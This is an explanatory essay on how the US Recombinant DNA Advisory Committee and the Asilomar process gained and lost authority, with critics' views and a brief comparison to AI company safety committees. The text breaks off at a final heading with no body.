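# How voluntary research oversight bodies gain, keep and lose authority: the recombinant DNA committee and AI company safety committees

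## What a voluntary review body is and what happened to the American gene committee

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was a panel of scientists and a smaller number of non-scientists that advised the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1974 to 2019. It dealt with research that moved genes from one organism into another and, from the 1980s, with research that put genes into people. NIH created it after biologists in the field paused some of their own experiments and asked for such a committee.

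For about two decades, the RAC's advice largely settled which gene experiments federally funded scientists could run, although no statute ever required researchers to obey it. By the late 1980s, a doctor at a university that took NIH money for such research normally could not put a gene into a patient until the committee had voted on the plan and the NIH director had agreed. The committee lost the power to approve trials in 1997, gave up most of its reviews in 2016 and stopped reviewing altogether in 2019. A renamed successor, which advised on new biotechnologies in general, lasted until 2025. The puzzle is how a committee with so little legal authority gained so much power and why it could not keep it.

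The RAC was a voluntary oversight body, meaning a group that reviews research without a statute ordering researchers to obey it. Such a body gets its power from funding terms, contracts, reputation or the threat of law, so a scientist who ignored the RAC could face serious consequences.

### Genes, trials and reviewers

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, which researchers first did in the early 1970s. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977), the biochemist Maxine Singer describes a typical experiment. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a small, independent piece of DNA, often a ring from a bacterium, that serves as a carrier. The researcher then cuts up DNA from another species, joins the fragments to the carrier, and puts the joined DNA into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it. This can enable a bacterium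 to make a useful product such as insulin. Scientists worried that a harmless bacterium might also become able to cause disease, and then escape from the laboratory.

Gene therapy applies recombinant DNA techniques to patients. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Human Gene Therapy* (1984), a background paper for the US Congress, defined it as deliberately giving a patient genetic material to correct a specific genetic defect. Its example was a child with an inherited immune deficiency, whose bone marrow cells would receive a working copy of the faulty gene. NIH prefers the wider term "human gene transfer", which also covers studies that put a gene into people for other purposes, such as marking cells so that doctors can track them. Reviewers read the protocol, which is the written plan of an experiment or trial.

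Two local committees read it at the hospital or university. The institutional biosafety committee checks recombinant DNA work for dangers to staff and surroundings, for instance by looking at how well the laboratory contains the material and what happens after a spill. The institutional review board protects research participants by weighing their risks against the likely benefits and making sure they have given informed consent.

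Two federal agencies sit above the local committees, and they have different kinds of power over researchers. NIH runs laboratories but mainly funds research, and it can attach conditions to its money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a regulator, so anyone who wants to test a new drug or gene product in people needs its permission first, whoever is paying.

### Guidelines and regulations

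A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it by statute, and it legally binds everyone within its scope. When NIH (1976) announced the NIH Guidelines, the safety rules that the RAC drafted, on June 23 of that year, it applied them only to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and merely expected others to adopt them. Donald Fredrickson, the director who issued them, recalled in *Recombinant DNA and Genetic Experimentation* that an NIH director had long had the authority to set guidelines for researchers the agency supported, with no duty to hold hearings or invite comment. He added that a few months into the job he could not have explained how guidelines differed from regulations.

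Some officials in NIH's parent department wanted formal regulations, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), part of a review of the RAC that NIH had requested. They did not get them, so a company working with its own money had no legal duty to follow the Guidelines, as federal officials acknowledged in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*.

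The Guidelines applied to institutions as well as to individual grants. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997) restated that they covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received any NIH support for such research. A privately funded trial at a university hospital could therefore fall under them because a colleague there had an NIH grant for recombinant DNA work.

In April 1981 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) considered a proposal from two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, to turn the NIH Guidelines into a voluntary code of good practice with no penalties. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a rival text by Susan Gottesman, which kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

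### Four questions about authority

A committee may have the right to see every protocol and no right to stop any of them, so to say that it "has authority" settles little. Four questions bring out what a body can do:

- What must researchers submit to it?
- Who may refuse?
- What does defiance cost?
- Who can change or abolish the body?

A review body with approval power can stop work by withholding its consent. Advisory review looks similar from outside, and researchers may still have to submit their plans and sit through the discussion, but they are free to ignore the advice. The RAC did both kinds of review during its existence.

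**The RAC's authority at nine dates**

| Year | What researchers had to submit | Who could refuse | What defiance cost | Who could change or abolish the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | No protocols yet; the RAC's task was to draft rules | NIH, when it awarded grants | The grant | NIH, which had created it |
| 1976 | Hazard estimates and safety plans, with grant applications | NIH, with the RAC advising on hard cases | NIH funding | NIH director |
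| 1984 | Plans for human gene therapy, though none had arrived | Local committees, NIH director on the RAC's advice, FDA | Federal research funds for the whole institution | NIH director |
| 1990 | Human gene transfer protocols | As in 1984 | As in 1984 | NIH director |
| 1997 | The same protocols, for registration; novel ones went to public discussion | FDA and local committees; the RAC no longer | NIH funding for failing to register; no set penalty for ignoring advice | NIH director, who had proposed abolition in 1996 |
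| 2000 | The same protocols, before any participant enrolled | FDA and local committees, which had to wait for the RAC | NIH funding for enrolling early; a written reply if the RAC made recommendations | NIH director |
| 2016 | All protocols, for registration; the RAC saw only exceptional ones | FDA and local committees | NIH funding for skipping registration | NIH director |
| 2019 | Nothing to NIH; local review went on | FDA and local committees | Nothing, as far as the committee was concerned | NIH, which renamed it and gave it a new task |
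| 2025 | Nothing | FDA and local committees | Nothing | The administration, which closed it |

### From drafting rules to approving trials

NIH created the committee in October 1974, three months after a National Academy of Sciences panel asked for it (Institute of Medicine, *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology*, 2014). Its first job was to set interim conditions for grants, including a requirement that each institution form a committee on biological hazards, the forerunner of the biosafety committee. Its larger job was to write detailed rules based on the conclusions of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists had debated how to resume recombinant DNA research.

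The 1976 Guidelines banned some experiments for the time being, such as splicing in the genes for highly potent poisons like botulinus toxin or releasing any organism carrying recombinant DNA into the environment. They assigned every other experiment a safety level based on a guess at its hazard. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant using bacteria and carriers that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Inserting unsorted fragments of bird DNA into bacteria, for instance, required P3 and a specially weakened strain.

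Singer explained that scientists estimated the hazard of such experiments in their grant applications, and NIH's ordinary grant reviewers judged the estimates along with the science. Disputes that the reviewers could not settle went to the RAC or to the NIH office that served it, so the RAC did not check every experiment. The RAC also advised the director on which weakened strains were safe enough to certify, and it could allow exceptions to the limit on large-scale work with harmful products.

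Johnson outlined the procedure that governed changes to the Guidelines from December 1978. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee debated it in open session, and the director decided. Most of the later changes loosened the rules. In 1981 the RAC voted to exempt work with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies. The committee was thus giving up much of its review of laboratory research as research on patients was becoming a prospect.

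In 1984 the RAC formed a working group on human gene therapy. The Office of Technology Assessment described how a protocol would be reviewed. It had to pass the two local committees before NIH published it for public comment. The working group then examined it and reported to the RAC. If the RAC found that the protocol met its standards, the NIH director made the formal decision. The FDA also had to give its own permission. This process was in place before NIH had received any requests to begin a trial. The RAC approved its first human protocol in 1988, a study that used genes as markers. In 1990 researchers carried out the first approved gene transfer on a child with severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited failure of the immune system.

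A case in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's daily journal of official notices, illustrates what approval power meant in practice. Dr. Fakhrai wanted to inject brain cancer patients with their own tumor cells, genetically altered and irradiated. The RAC deferred the protocol by 16 votes to 0. In August Fakhrai submitted an experimental design, which a RAC reviewer accepted. A revised protocol followed in October, for formal approval at the December meeting, and the trial was on hold until that approval came.

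### From approval to advice, and from advice to closure

That same year NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take main responsibility for reviewing gene therapy protocols. The number of trials had grown quickly and many resembled one another, so investigators were taking similar plans through several layers of review. In July 1996 the NIH director went further and proposed to abolish the RAC and leave all approvals to the FDA, which already had that power by statute. NIH received 71 written comments. By November the director had decided to keep the committee but remove its approval power, and the change took effect in October 1997.

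In December 1996 the RAC endorsed the new structure by 12 votes to 0, with two abstentions, according to NIH. Its members argued more over whether they would learn what became of their advice. They rejected a motion to ask the FDA to report back, by 7 votes to 3, and voted 12 to 1 to require the investigators to report instead.

In October 2000 the RAC regained some leverage when NIH changed the order of review. The RAC could now delay a trial, though it still could not forbid one. Previously, a protocol reached the RAC only after both local committees had approved it. NIH's *Office of Biotechnology Activities; Recombinant DNA Research* (2000) barred investigators from enrolling anyone until the RAC had finished its review, and told biosafety committees to withhold final approval until then. Investigators also had to answer each RAC recommendation in writing, but they could do so up to 20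 working days after the first participant enrolled. The RAC had backed an earlier version of the change in review order shortly before Jesse Gelsinger, a participant in a gene therapy trial, died in 1999.

Under the rules that NIH (2016) adopted next, the RAC reviewed a protocol only if a local committee asked for its help and NIH agreed that the trial involved a specified kind of novelty or uncertainty, such as a delivery method never before used in people. The NIH director could also select protocols that raised serious scientific, social or ethical concerns. According to figures NIH gave when it amended the Guidelines again in April 2019, about 20 percent of protocols had gone to public review before the 2016 rules, and about 1 percent met the new criteria. The 2019 amendment ended protocol registration and the RAC's reviews, and NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology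 and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* describes the committee's role as making recommendations to the director and offering a public forum.

NExTRAC's members learned in May 2025 that the committee would close, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026). Gostin had chaired the Institute of Medicine's review of the RAC. The committee held its last meeting online on September 29. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) allotted two hours, beginning with a tribute to the committee's accomplishments. In *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 75 advisory committees that the US health department ended in 2025, 49 of them at NIH.

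The committee that wrote the Guidelines no longer exists, but biosafety committees still apply them to gene therapy trials at institutions with NIH funding for such research. If a grantee breaks the terms of an award, NIH can still withhold payments, or suspend or end the award, according to its *Remedies for Noncompliance or Enforcement Actions*.

### Safety committees at AI companies

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence have a safety committee, a body inside or attached to the company that reviews the risks of its models. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its nonprofit's board. Such a committee may work from a safety framework, the company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before development or release continues. People compare these committees with the RAC because they also review work that the people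 doing it consider potentially dangerous, generally without a law that requires the company to obey them. The four questions apply with little change, with the committee reviewing a model instead of a protocol and refusal meaning a delay in the model's development or release. However, the RAC belonged to an agency that paid for research, while a safety committee is part of or attached to a company that earns money by releasing the models the committee reviews.

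## The view that scientists can govern their own field

One explanation of the RAC's authority is that scientists earned it. Biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, paused some of their own experiments, and drafted the rules that NIH adopted. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the call for a pause, still defended this account decades later. He shared much of this view with David Baltimore and Maxine Singer, who organized the Asilomar conference with him, and with Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the Guidelines.

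In its strongest form, their case is that the people who do the research understand it in detail, so they are the first to notice that an experiment might be dangerous. They can act quickly because they need to persuade only a small circle of colleagues, not a legislature. They can also revise their rules as evidence arrives, while a statute written in alarm may stay in force long after the alarm has passed. Singer wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were trying to stop any interest in legislation because it would be inflexible, as Katja Grace notes in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Grace wrote this case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church for it.

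### The experiment Berg gave up

In 1971 Berg's laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg at first saw no real danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but Mertz told him she would drop the project. After talking to colleagues, Berg decided not to put the recombinant DNA into bacteria.

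The alarm came from inside biology, but not from the man in charge of the experiment. Part of the reason, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), is that many molecular biologists had trained in chemistry or genetics and had received only rudimentary instruction in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug as the only barrier. Pollack later said that he would probably have rationalized away his worries if they had concerned his own work. Grace found that Berg, Singer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had all noticed the same habit in their colleagues, who thought their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. This suggests that expertise helps most when the expert has no stake in the experiment.

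The question returned in June 1973, when the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. Meanwhile scientists were requesting plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA used as carriers. Some planned the kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Berg recalled being "really shocked". His committee met in April 1974 and agreed to ask for a temporary halt.

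### The letter of July 1974

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. This type also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
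- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For a third group of experiments, which put animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked researchers to weigh their plans carefully, because many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that resemble parts of tumor viruses. It did not ask them to stop, so most of the field could carry on. Grace reports that the committee kept its list short partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it.

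The eleven signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the method and had much to lose from a pause. They acknowledged that they were acting on risks that were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen. They asked NIH to set up the committee that became the RAC, and called for an international meeting early the following year.

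### How the Asilomar statement was agreed

The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar Conference Center on the California coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists. The organizers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, people the session chairmen chose, and experts who could help assess the hazards. Historians have criticized how few outsiders these criteria let in.

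Working groups had met beforehand to draft papers on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. In their free time, participants also held workshops on how to build bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening several lawyers spoke, and the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. Grace found wide agreement that the session frightened the audience members and made them more willing to accept restrictions.

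The organizers had written a provisional statement by the end of the third day. They expected no consensus and hoped to avoid a vote, according to Grace, but the participants insisted on voting. On the final morning they debated the statement section by section and voted on amended proposals by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume under suitable safeguards. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the document. The organizers then redrafted it to reflect the votes and later written comments, and some participants disliked how much it had changed.

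Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) rests on the principles that scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The participants admitted that these estimates would be intuitive at first, so they wanted protection to start high and change as knowledge improved. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and deferred a few, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs and those with toxin genes.

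### Matching containment to hazard

The RAC first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the next 16 months. The committee adopted a draft in December 1975, and Fredrickson presented it to a meeting of scientific and public representatives in February. He sent the RAC a list of questions in April before deciding on the final text. The final guidelines turned Asilomar's rough categories into two scales that researchers had to use together.

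Physical containment had four levels, starting with ordinary good practice at P1. P2 added precautions such as enclosed cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. P3 laboratories had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air flowed in rather than out. P4 required airlocks, showers, and airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through attached gloves.

The scale for biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard K-12 strain of *E. coli*, which does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain that scientists had weakened, for instance by making it depend on nutrients scarce in nature. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, on average only one such bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required an EK2 system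 that had also passed tests in animals. Singer noted that by January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

Suppose a biologist at the time wanted to find the human gene for insulin by cutting up all the DNA in a sample of adult tissue and putting the fragments into *E. coli*. The experiment was not on the banned list, so the required precautions depended first on where the DNA came from. Humans are primates, and primate DNA called for the strictest precautions because its genes might work in the human body and the tissue might harbor viruses that infect people. The biologist also did not know which genes each fragment carried, which raised the estimated hazard further. The experiment therefore required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system was available, so it could go ahead only in one of the few P4 laboratories.

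The requirements fell as the biologist learned more about the DNA.

**Containment for putting human DNA into *E. coli* under the 1976 Guidelines**

| What the researcher inserted | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Unsorted fragments from adult tissue | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Unsorted fragments from embryonic tissue, which is less likely to contain viruses | P3 and EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99 percent pure and with no harmful genes | One step lower on either scale than for unsorted fragments, for example P3 and EK2 |
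| A copied fragment that the researcher had thoroughly studied and found harmless | P2 and EK1 |

The scheme gave researchers a practical reason to find out what they were handling, but it looked more exact than it was. Singer called the hazards and the estimates of them "conjectural and speculative", and the RAC had no record of accidents to show whether monkey DNA was riskier than bird DNA.

### The evidence that lowered the estimates

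In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about the bacterial strain *E. coli* K-12. Doctors had taken it from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s, and laboratories around the world had grown it ever since. The experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a germ that causes disease. This answered the fear that a laboratory accident would start an epidemic of altered K-12.

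The Falmouth conclusion left some questions open. K-12 survives passage through the gut, so it might transfer its plasmid to a hardier bacterium there, although the available data suggested that this happened very rarely. The conclusion also covered only one strain, and NIH went on to hold separate meetings about experiments with viruses and with organisms that cause plant diseases.

NIH virologists Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, who was also a member of the RAC, directly tested the fear about tumor viruses. They chose polyoma, which readily infects mice and can cause tumors in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. They inserted its DNA into weakened K-12, gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and checked whether the mice caught the virus. If bacteria could deliver a working tumor virus to an animal, it should have happened here. Time described the planned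 tumor virus experiments as "worst case" tests, to be run in a sealed P4 trailer behind a barbed-wire fence at NIH.

The mice that received the living bacteria did not become infected, which was good evidence that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA were far less dangerous than the virus itself. The test addressed exactly the kind of experiment that had worried Pollack, but it involved only one virus and one weakened strain. According to the magazine Grist, the historian Susan Wright has objected that scientists chose weakened bacteria partly for political reasons and that some test animals did develop tumors. In 1979 NIH told a press conference that this form of research was "perfectly safe", a stronger claim than the tests could support.

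Talbot wrote that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. This record could miss rare or slow harms, but it is strong evidence that ordinary experiments were unlikely to start outbreaks.

### Loosening the rules, 1978 to 1982

Revising the Guidelines took longer than one would expect from the case for self-government. The RAC began revising them in the spring of 1977, and NIH published a first proposal that September. After a public meeting and further scientific workshops, it published a second in July 1978, which filled 136 pages of the Federal Register. NIH mailed the second proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held another hearing. The new Guidelines came out on December 22. Six days earlier, somebody had sent the US health secretary a telegram, supposedly from the Vatican,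 reading "Habemus regimen recombinatum". Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls it as celebrating the end of a long struggle.

The 1978 version of the rules lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. By then, scientists were no longer the only people writing the rules. The RAC had begun with 14 members, all scientists, and had added two laypeople in 1976 at its own suggestion. The 1978 version expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. It also required each local biosafety committee to have at least two members from outside the institution.

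NIH changed the Guidelines about every three months under the amendment procedure that came with the 1978 version. It exempted more kinds of experiment, lowered containment levels again and dropped many requirements for advance approval. The RAC also considered requests to exceed the ten-liter limit on certain experiments. Companies submitted such requests voluntarily, and NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

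Baltimore and Campbell made the boldest proposal, a purely voluntary code. Both men had taken the dangers seriously. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter, and Campbell, a Stanford biologist, had warned before Asilomar that giving bacteria the ability to take nitrogen from the air carried a minute chance of catastrophe. The RAC nevertheless voted for Gottesman's mandatory version, and the rules NIH issued in August 1982 were much less strict than those of 1976 but still mandatory.

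The RAC's vote to keep compliance mandatory counts against the view that professional responsibility was enough. By then, most members had accepted that the original risk estimates were too high, and they were willing to drop a large share of the requirements. But they still wanted scientists to be required to follow the rules that remained.

### Did the pause work?

Grace concludes that scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, even though many disagreed with it and nobody enforced it. The National Library of Medicine gives the same account. The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests, because Grace relies partly on what Berg wrote 30 years later, and no inspectors visited laboratories at the time. But a violation would have been hard to hide in such a small field. The pause also lasted only about seven months and covered only two types of experiment.

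Compliance was harder to maintain once a valuable result was within reach. Yi cites the race to clone the insulin gene after Asilomar, in which a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of the conference. The case shows that obedience to a brief pause is weak evidence about how people will behave in a longer competition, though one breach does not mean that scientists generally ignored the Guidelines.

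The moratorium almost certainly prevented experiments, since some scientists had been planning the work that Berg had abandoned, but it probably prevented no disease. Grace judges that the dangers Asilomar was meant to avert were "close to non-existent", and Berg told her that nobody looking back could cite a harmful incident from the method. MIRI published her conclusions with the caution that nobody had independently vetted them, but they fit the results from Falmouth and the mouse experiments.

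Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1974. Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. Berg conceded that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but thought caution was sensible without data. He told Grace that the members of his committee privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, although none could say it was zero. A small chance of a very large disaster can justify a pause of a few months, so the absence of a disaster does not prove Watson right. Gene experiments have also sometimes surprised their designers. Church gave Grace the example of a mousepox virus that became more harmful when researchers added an immune system gene they thought would make it less harmful.

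Grace also asks what would have happened if the dangers had been real. The containment rules would have helped, but perhaps not by much. Scientists had weakened many strains by removing a gene for making an essential nutrient, so that the bacteria would starve in a sewer or a human gut. Church and his colleagues later broke open wild *E. coli* next to such strains and found that the weakened bacteria could live on the contents. Even effective rules might only have delayed a disaster. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. Those precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they would delay the catastrophe by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilization.

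Asilomar's clearest benefit was safer everyday laboratory work, which the 1974 letter had barely mentioned. Berg and Church both told Grace that the conference improved safety by making chemists and geneticists learn how to handle microbes. Berg also believed that scientists won public trust by pointing out the risks of their own work before anyone else did. But Baltimore thought that worry about artificial organisms had probably drawn attention away from natural germs, which he still considered the more promising material for weapons.

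The history includes no case in which the evidence turned out badly. From 1977 onward, nearly every important finding allowed scientists to do more of what they already wanted to do, so the RAC's members gave up little by following the evidence. Grace thinks the scientists could have moved particular experiments into stricter categories if those experiments had looked more dangerous. She is unsure whether they would have halted a large part of the field because of a moderate but unproven risk. Many attendees at Asilomar were eager to get back to their experiments, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

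## The view that self-governance kept decisions from the public

The scientists at Asilomar asked how they could do recombinant DNA research safely. Critics accept that this was a reasonable question but object that scientists made it almost the only one. The best known critics are the historians Susan Wright and Benjamin Hurlbut, the philosopher of science Sheldon Krimsky, and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and politics. They argue that biologists gained authority partly by deciding what would count as a risk.

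Critics argue that a new technology raises questions about who will own it and what people should use it for, as well as how to avoid accidents, and that scientists have special knowledge of only some of these. In their view, if scientists define the problem as laboratory accidents, they become the obvious people to solve it, and everyone else looks like an amateur. A government agency then turns the scientists' solution into policy. By the time other people get a say, laboratories are using the technology and companies have invested in it, so the public can only react.

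*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarizes Hurlbut's conclusion that a society should shape its technologies according to a shared idea of the public good, rather than leave that to people who stand to profit from them. Jasanoff and Hurlbut have proposed new global institutions to bring a wider range of views into such decisions.

Wright's *Molecular Politics* compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982. It puts more weight on power, describing interest groups that competed to control the new technology. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Spineless. Again*, quotes an email in which Wright called Asilomar "an inherently political event". In her view, the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organizers had to keep out basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

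### What the organizers left out

When David Baltimore opened the conference, he ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military use, according to Yi. He excluded the first because arguments about values and politics might obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The organizers knew that many participants were worried about weapons, but they feared an alarmist overreaction and said that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the matter, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarizes a Nature article by the historian Matthew Cobb.

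*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) points out that signing the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from then starting a secret weapons program, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar took part in it. Fredrickson recalls that the delegation's spokesman wistfully gave the impression that molecular biology was lagging in his country. A debate about weapons probably would not have exposed the program, since the delegates had every reason to keep quiet. But it could have added deliberate misuse to the list of hazards, and containment does not protect against someone who intends to release an organism.

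The organizers also briefly considered inviting people who could speak about ethics, including Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When the head of a working group asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who controls the direction of research. The organizers did not invite him. He belonged to Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists. In an open letter to the conference, the group asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed the letter. Still, the organizers did not try to shut out every critic. Berg had invited the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who signed the letter but did not attend.

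Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, Green recalls being one of only five nonscientists invited. Journalists could attend if they agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended.

This guest list weakened even the discussion of safety. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked the plasmid working group to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that could cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. Krimsky later suggested that the organizers could have asked health organizations to nominate specialists in infectious disease, invited papers openly, and approached environmental and occupational health groups. This is the critics' most practical point, because such guests could have improved the conference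 without changing its subject.

The organizers were fairly open about their motives. In November 1974 Baltimore told an audience at MIT that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to constrain researchers too much. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote him as adding, "We're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest." The historian Charles Weiner, who was listening, admired their effort to be responsible but wondered how scientists could exclude the public from a matter that should concern them, according to Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*. Weiner later built an archive at MIT that included interviews with 122 people involved in the controversy, and most subsequent histories depend on it.

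### The patent and Genentech

Few participants knew how far commercialization had advanced, though Baltimore had not listed it among the forbidden subjects. In 1973 John Morrow, a student of Berg's, had worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied the frog DNA and made RNA from it, which suggested that they might one day produce human hormones. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read about the experiment in the New York Times and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Reimers also approached Berg, who had reservations about patenting academic work.

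**Safety rules and commercial steps, 1974 to 1978**

| Period | Safety | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1974 | Cohen and Boyer sign the letter asking for a pause, published July 26 | Cohen reports the invention to Stanford's licensing office on June 24 |
| November 1974 | The pause is in force | Stanford applies for the patent |
| Early 1975 | Scientists meet at Asilomar in February | The patent office accepts most of the claims on the method in March |
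| First half of 1976 | NIH issues the Guidelines on June 23 | Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson found Genentech in April |
| Late 1978 | NIH loosens the Guidelines in December | Genentech and its partners clone an artificial insulin gene in September |

In January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg about the patent. Stanford had left him off the list of inventors and wanted him to sign away any claim, but he refused. He also asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that NIH had mainly paid for. Stanford officials met in Berg's office and discussed whether to drop the application or hand it to an outside body, but they went ahead with the application. Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety at Asilomar, and did not tell the participants. When Robert Helling, another scientist who had worked on the experiments, asked Cohen about the patent there, Cohen refused to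 discuss it.

None of this shows that the organizers called the conference to make money. Berg had started worrying about his own experiment in 1971, before there was anything to patent. Cohen wrote just before the meeting that he would not gain personally, and he voted against the final statement. But the patent eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the two inventors, according to the South Seattle Emerald. Because the participants were judging one another's claims about risk, they should have known who stood to profit if the research resumed.

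Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH Guidelines. Reimers had made a more modest claim, telling NIH that the main safeguard was responsible conduct by scientists.

The rules did influence Genentech's work. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he arranged for two chemists to build an artificial gene instead. An artificial gene could not carry hidden viruses, so the company avoided the strict requirements by removing the hazard. This was a success for the scientists' approach, but it had no bearing on who should own the result.

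### When nonscientists joined the RAC

The RAC's original members were all scientists. At their first meeting, on February 28, 1975, they adopted the provisional statement that scientists at Asilomar had agreed on among themselves the day before. It became the interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

Accounts differ on when the public gained a voice on the committee because the change came in two steps. The first two laypeople joined in 1976, but the committee had no seats reserved for the public until the revised Guidelines of December 1978. The six reserved seats held just under a quarter of the votes, so these members could raise awkward questions but could not block a decision. They were also expected to know fields such as law or public health, so the rule brought in more experts from other fields than ordinary citizens.

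NIH had heard demands for broader membership before it issued the first Guidelines. At a public hearing on the draft, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that people might think researchers had a stake in the rules they recommended, and he suggested consulting civic groups as well as scientists. Wright sorted the dissenters at the hearing into those who thought experiments were spreading before anyone understood the risks, those who worried about privately funded research that the rules would not cover, and those who wanted more public representation. NIH nevertheless published rules much like those its scientific advisers had recommended.

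### The citizens' review in Cambridge

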